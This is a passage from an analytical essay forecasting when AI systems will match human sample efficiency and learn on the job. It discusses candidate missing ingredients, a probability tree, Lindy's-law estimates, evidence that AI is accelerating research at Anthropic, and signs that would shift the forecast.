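The novelty term is large when the agent reaches a situation it has rarely seen, either in the current game or in its whole training, and β sets how much the term counts. Agent57 was the first system to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known Atari collection. The games include Private Eye, where EfficientZero V2 does little better than random play after two hours.

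However, Agent57 took nearly 80 billion frames to beat the human score on every game. At 60 frames a second, that is over 40 years of play. Curiosity helped the agent find rewards it would otherwise have missed, but didn't make it learn quickly. The agent in Dubey and colleagues' experiment also had a curiosity reward and was still far slower than people.

A richer set of rewards might do more. Knoche thinks that simple ones like curiosity are easy to rediscover, but that evolution found the more specialised human drives through an enormous search, and that finding substitutes would take a lot of computing. He says that even Byrnes, who has written so much about rewards, doesn't think they explain most of the gap.

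### Programs and symbols

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, expect human-level AI to need symbols or programs as well as neural networks. A program is a compact way to store what a learner has learned. If a puzzle's rule is "reflect the shape and make it blue", a learner that writes this as two instructions can apply it to a grid of any size. It might also need only one or two examples to find the rule, because few short programs would fit them.

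Lake and colleagues describe a system of this kind that learned handwritten characters from a single example each by inferring the pen strokes that could have produced them. Its designers built in some of its knowledge about strokes. A general learner would have to acquire such knowledge itself.

The other difficulty is search. With 20 possible instructions, there are

20¹⁰ ≈ 10¹³

programs of ten steps, and every further step multiplies the number by 20. People presumably don't check them one by one. Chollet's answer is to have a neural network suggest which programs to try first.

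Language models have made this approach look less necessary. Chollet designed the original ARC puzzles to resist systems that rely on memorised patterns, yet language models now solve nearly all of them. Models also write and run ordinary programs, and use proof checkers to test their mathematics. Marcus could fairly call that a combination of neural networks and symbols. On the four-grade scale, though, it is mostly grade 1 or 3, because the models still learn by gradient descent and the symbolic software is a tool or a source of reward. Program search would be exotic if the system stored what it learns in the programs themselves.

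### What companies are betting on

The leading labs put most of their effort into scale and reinforcement learning, but they also fund less familiar work. Google researchers developed Titans and Hope, which are about grade 2. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind announced plans at the start of 2025 to build very large models that simulate the world, which could support a grade 3 learning loop.

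Most of the new companies that Transformer describes are also working on world models or reinforcement learning. LeCun's AMI Labs clearly belongs in grade 3, and so does Sutton and Javed's Oak Lab, because Oak's agents are meant to keep learning. Meeting Oak's 20-watt power target may require unfamiliar hardware, but Sutton's published fix for loss of plasticity still relies on backpropagation.

Grade 4 has fewer backers. Chollet co-founded Ndea in 2025 to pursue program search guided by deep learning. Kerjan and colleagues work at Rain AI, and the British research agency ARIA helped to fund their study; Gower is at the University of Cambridge and Nokia Bell Labs. Their research on equilibrium propagation is mainly aimed at cheaper, more efficient hardware rather than at learning from less data.

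At least one company keeps its work secret. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that AI is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", a description that fits any of the four grades.

Investment is a weak guide to which approach will work. Founders have to describe an idea well enough to raise money for it, which is easier if the idea resembles something that already works. According to Astral Codex Ten, labs also have little reason to risk a new approach while scaling still works, but they would probably try the many existing proposals if it stopped working.

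### Two reasons the future may look too familiar

Hindsight makes old breakthroughs seem obvious. In a comment on *Brains and backprop*, Christiano suggested that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and ordinary software of 2017, could plausibly have come close to that year's best AI within three years. He thought they would more likely than not succeed if they could also ask one yes-or-no question a month about which approach to explore.

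He offered some evidence for this. While writing about AI safety, he had independently come up with the algorithms behind AlphaGo Zero and a well-known type of image generator, so he concluded that such ideas come fairly naturally. But 36 yes-or-no answers are more help than they sound. In principle they can pick out one option from

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion.

Residual connections are only a plus sign, but someone still had to know that the plus sign was worth trying.

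The second bias affects any list of candidates, including the table of grades. People can list only ideas that someone has already had, and they describe those ideas in terms of existing methods. Knoche admits that this may apply to him. He also acknowledges that Byrnes may have better ideas but consider them too dangerous to publish.

Both biases make an exotic answer seem less likely than it is. Forecasts written down in advance are a useful check because hindsight can't have shaped them. Lake and colleagues' list erred in the opposite direction, by underestimating how much gradient descent could learn without a radical change. That is a good reason to put grades 1 to 3 ahead of grade 4. But it is only one list, and its complaint about how much data the machines need has held up best.

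## Turning the judgement into a forecast

To forecast a date, someone who has decided that a familiar ingredient is probably missing also needs a probability for each of the three answers, a guess at how long each would take, and a clear event to predict. Suppose the event is the release of an AI system that learns an unfamiliar office job about as quickly as a good new employee and keeps what it learns. AI could change a great deal of work before then, so predicting its date is not the same as predicting AI's impact.

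### A tree with three branches

All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Branch | Chance that it is true | Years until success is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| No ingredient needed | 30% | 3 |
| Familiar ingredient needed | 50% | 6 |
| Exotic ingredient needed | 20% | 20 |

The first branch still has a wait, because developers would have to extend contexts and build more training environments. If the yearly chance of success stays constant within each branch, the overall chance of success within t years is

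P(t) = 0.3 × (1 − 2^(−t/3)) + 0.5 × (1 − 2^(−t/6)) + 0.2 × (1 − 2^(−t/20))

This passes 50% after about 5.8 years, in late 2032. In the next table, the familiar branch stays at 50% and the split between the other two varies.

| Exotic ingredient needed | No ingredient needed | Chance of success by December 2031 | Even odds by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 56% | early 2031 | 2042 |
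| 20% | 30% | 46% | late 2032 | 2054 |
| 40% | 10% | 35% | mid-2035 | 2068 |

Raising the chance of an exotic answer from 20% to 40% delays the 50% date by less than three years but the 90% date by 14 years. So whether the ingredient is exotic matters most for estimating how late success could come.

The probabilities should change as time passes. If three years go by without success, the chance that no ingredient is needed falls from 30% to 22%, because early success was likely if none was needed. The chance of an exotic answer rises from 20% to 26%.

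The 20-year wait for an exotic ingredient is a guess too. Cutting it to eight years would bring the even-odds date forward only to the start of 2032, but it would bring the 90% date forward from 2054 to 2045.

### How long breakthroughs take

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued that human-level AI isn't necessarily far away even if language models can't reach it, because the next big idea could come soon. His estimate of the timing relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more.

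To derive the rule, let G be the total number of years between the last breakthrough and the next one, of which T have already passed. If we have no reason to think that we are early or late in this gap, the fraction T/G is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The next breakthrough comes within t years if G is at most T + t, which means that the fraction is at least T/(T + t). The chance of that is

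1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t).

The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. The same rule gives a 50% chance within nine years and a 10% chance that the wait will exceed 81 years.

The answer depends heavily on which event starts the clock. Alexander's essay lists several landmarks, which give very different estimates:

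| Last breakthrough | Years since | Chance of the next within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptrons, 1967 | 59 | 5% | 14% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16% | 38% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 25% | 53% |
| Human feedback and chatbots, 2022 | 4 | 43% | 71% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 60% | 83% |

Alexander uses 2017 and 2010, since critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say that the field went wrong with language models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives some support for using 2024, because it found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, apparently driven by reasoning models. But an advance can have large effects without being very new, and reasoning models rely on a learning rule from 1992. If the missing piece is a learning rule unlike gradient descent, the comparison should be with deep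 learning or the perceptron, which implies a longer wait.

The rule also assumes that one breakthrough is enough. If breakthroughs of a given size arrive at a steady but unknown rate, the rule extends to n of them:

chance of at least n within t years = (t/(T + t))ⁿ

Two advances as big as the transformer then have a 6% chance of arriving within three years, and the wait for an even chance grows from nine years for one advance to 22 for both. According to Transformer, Karpathy thinks the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning. For four papers as important as the transformer, the wait for an even chance would be 48 years. If each paper only had to match the 2024 advance in reasoning, it would be 11 years. Counting the missing ideas is not much use without judging how big they are.

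Then somebody has to turn the idea into a working system. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander says developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. A lab could quickly give a new method enough computing to train a model the size of a human brain. This is plausible if the method runs well on today's chips, though engineers would still have to make it reliable. If that took two years, the chance of a working system within three years would fall from 25% to 1/(9 + 1), or 10%, while the chance within ten years would fall only from 53% to 47%.

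Alexander thinks the rule is, if anything, too pessimistic. Later breakthroughs may be harder because researchers find the easiest ideas first, but he argues that growing fields also gain researchers, which roughly cancels this out. AI has gained them unusually fast, and AI systems will add to their number. But if labs avoid new approaches while scaling still works, most of the new researchers are not looking for the missing piece, so their number is a poor guide to how soon someone will find it.

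### Whether several ideas are missing

We can't use the rule to estimate how many breakthroughs remain. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Abram, Tsvi argues that there are probably several. Abram gives odds of about 50% to 60% that AI will reach general intelligence and begin rapidly improving itself by around 2030.

Tsvi argues that general intelligence depends on a number of algorithmic ideas that computers don't contain by default. Evolution found them through an enormous search that tested each design over a lifetime, but people have found only a few. The abilities of language models don't show that we have the rest, because those abilities may need less general intelligence than everyone expected. Tsvi also doubts that models can pick up the missing ideas from text, since mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out nearly all their false starts.

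Because there is so little evidence about what is missing, Tsvi spreads the probability over a long period and gives less than a 4% chance that the labs' current work will lead to general intelligence by 2030. The extended waiting-time rule gives a similar figure, a (4/20)² = 4% chance of two breakthroughs as big as deep learning within four years, although Tsvi didn't use that rule.

Abram replies that the labs have already changed course twice, by adding human feedback in 2022 and reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2024. If a model turns out badly, they can also train another, whereas people may not get a second chance if a safety measure fails against a superintelligence. The labs don't have to fix every weakness either, because a model that is good enough at AI research could help fix the rest.

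The two changes of direction are good evidence that labs can quickly adopt familiar ingredients, but weaker evidence about exotic ones, because both added a training stage to the same kind of network. Abram also hopes that larger models and the methods from the BabyLM Challenge will fix poor generalisation. But in the available measurements, a larger network reduces the data needed by only a modest factor, so most of the improvement would have to come from better training.

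Tsvi and Abram wrote before AI systems began to prove long-open conjectures. Those proofs weaken Tsvi's claim that models do badly on truly novel tasks, but not Tsvi's other complaint that models need far more data than people do.

Abram also thinks the yearly chance of success will fall sharply after 2030, because developers can't keep increasing their spending on computing at the present rate. A forecaster who agrees would replace the tree's constant yearly chance with one that is high for a few years and then drops, and should therefore expect success either fairly soon or much later.

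### Whether AI could find the ingredient

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made a related argument in reply to Patel in 2025. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job by 2032, while Kokotajlo put the even-odds date at the end of 2028. Kokotajlo saw this as their only serious disagreement. He expected AI to surpass the best human programmers around early 2028 and then speed up research so much that an idea otherwise expected in 2032 would arrive later in 2028.

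In his scenario, developers first train the model further every week, then every day, on data that increasingly comes from real work. This clumsy method gradually gives way to a more elegant one, without a sudden discovery. Another person who replied to Patel expected AI to automate AI research fully before it could match the best human learners in sample efficiency, by making up for its inefficiency with extra computing and practice. If so, AI wouldn't need human-like sample efficiency to discover how to achieve it.

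The best evidence about how much AI already speeds up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between August and October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

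METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI use, though the estimate is very uncertain. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

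Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal polls described in The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. METR considers this very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and a company doesn't make progress 12 times faster just because each person finishes their tasks faster.

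It is unclear whether the doubling extends to finding a new way to learn. METR is unsure how well its estimate carries over to broader and less well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's index favours tasks that are easy to check. People at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR concludes that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

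Suppose that finding the ingredient would take six more years at the old pace, half spent on coding and experiments that AI can speed up and half on thinking that it can't. If AI made the first half ten times faster, the wait would fall to

3/10 + 3 = 3.3 years.

If AI could speed up only a fifth of the work, the wait would be 4.9 years. The size of the speed-up therefore matters less than the share of the work it covers.

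Researchers disagree about that share. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make each researcher more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. According to one response to the piece, faster coding lets people test more product ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before. Tsvi expects the same of algorithmic ideas, which take long struggle and which most researchers never have. Tsvi also doubts that AI will more than double the speed of the search.

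That may be too pessimistic, because part of the search is well specified. A program can measure how many examples a model needs to learn a new skill, so AI agents could test thousands of changes to a small network and keep those that lower the number. They would be less likely to find a method that looks worse than existing ones until somebody trains it at large scale. So AI will probably speed up the search for a familiar ingredient more than for an exotic one.

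Forecasts of fully automated AI research also differ widely. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) METR's *Notes* lists a simple model by Kwa from February 2026 that predicts 99% automation in about 2032. If research on every branch of the tree ran at twice the old pace from December 2028, the even-odds date would move from late 2032 to late 2030, and the 90% date from 2054 to 2041.

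### How earlier forecasts have done

| Who | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | A major bottleneck that nobody will solve in the next few years | Correct so far |
| Amodei, August 2025 | Continual learning is not as difficult as it seems | Too vague to score |
| Sholto Douglas | Solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | No public sign of it, with under four weeks left |
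| Karpathy | A major update to the algorithms, a few big papers away | No date to check |
| Nathan Lambert | Scaling will give something indistinguishable from human learning "for free" | Models learn better from notes, but still fall well short of this |
| Anthropic | AGI by early 2027 | Not yet due |

Later in 2025, Sutskever went on Patel's podcast and agreed with him that the lack of continual learning was a serious problem. That diagnosis can't be scored because it doesn't predict anything by a particular date.

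Douglas's prediction is the most useful because it has a deadline, but "satisfying" is vague. Someone who counts improved note-taking as continual learning could say he was half right. The prediction would have been easier to judge if he had named a test in advance, such as whether a released model can learn a skill on the job and still perform it a month later without notes.

Suppose a reader had given equal weight to an optimistic view with a 70% chance of success in 2026 and a cautious view with a 7% chance. If the year ends without success, the optimistic view should keep

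0.30/(0.30 + 0.93) = 24%

of the weight. The update should be a little smaller in practice, because a lab might have a solution that it hasn't announced.

Anthropic's forecast is also hard to score, in this case because the company hasn't made clear how probable it considers its prediction. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points this out, though it notes that some of the company's statements sound like more than 50%. Redwood expects the prediction to have clearly failed by mid-2027. It also expects AI to make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast by early 2027. This speedup looks reasonable given METR's findings, though METR measured how fast the models improved, not how fast the engineers worked.

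Other forecasters underestimated the acceleration. Zvi reports that METR's own team didn't expect it to be substantial, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The public record is short, but it includes people who underestimated progress on checkable tasks and others who overestimated progress on durable learning, so a forecast that extrapolates from one to the other is likely to be wrong.

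Surveys have the same gap. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The experts gave a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters 8%, that the growth of effective compute would accelerate threefold by 2029. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in how well developers use it. Both groups thought improvements made after pretraining were the most likely to accelerate.

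The survey didn't cover whether a new learning algorithm is necessary, so it can't supply the tree's probabilities. It does show how much informed people disagree about the speed of research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which describes a July 2025 expert workshop on automating AI research, reports a similar division between observers who expect rapid acceleration and others who see AI as one more software tool.

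### What should change a reader's mind

An observation should move the forecast according to how much more likely it is on one branch than on the others. If a result is twice as likely when the missing piece is exotic as on the other two branches, a reader who gave the exotic branch 20% should raise it to 33%. If the other two branches shrink in proportion, the even-odds date would move about a year later, to late 2033.

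Some results would favour the view that no ingredient is missing:

- A released model works in an unfamiliar job for six months with frozen weights, and by the end it clearly outperforms a fresh copy that lacks its notes.
- The benefit of practice keeps growing with each generation of models, although developers haven't changed how the models learn.
- Learning one field from notes makes a model faster at learning the next.

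Others would favour a familiar ingredient:

- A trillion-parameter model updates its weights through hundreds of varied lessons, keeps its old skills, and beats the same model using notes.
- A single world model, trained on many kinds of experience, reduces the real practice needed for a new task to a tenth.
- A lab removes one such addition from a successful system and finds that much of its ability to learn on the job disappears.

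And some would favour an exotic one:

- Models keep setting records on checkable tasks, while the number of examples they need to learn an unfamiliar skill hardly falls, even after labs have tried world models and weight updates at full scale.
- A small system that doesn't use gradient descent learns several unrelated skills from roughly the experience a person would need.
- Neuroscientists identify the cortex's learning rule, and networks that use it need far less data than equally large networks trained with backpropagation.

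The first exotic sign resembles a scenario that Beren Millidge, technology chief of the AI company Zyphra, described in a September discussion with Patel. When asked what technical obstacle could keep superintelligence from transforming the world by 2036, he suggested that models might master everything people put into a benchmark but not generalise well beyond it. He thinks this is unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent.

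In the same discussion, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, said that people are repeatedly amazed by a new model and call it AGI, but that it starts to seem dumb after a month or so of use. First impressions are therefore weak evidence for any branch. It would be better to check after a few months whether daily users have stopped correcting the same mistakes.
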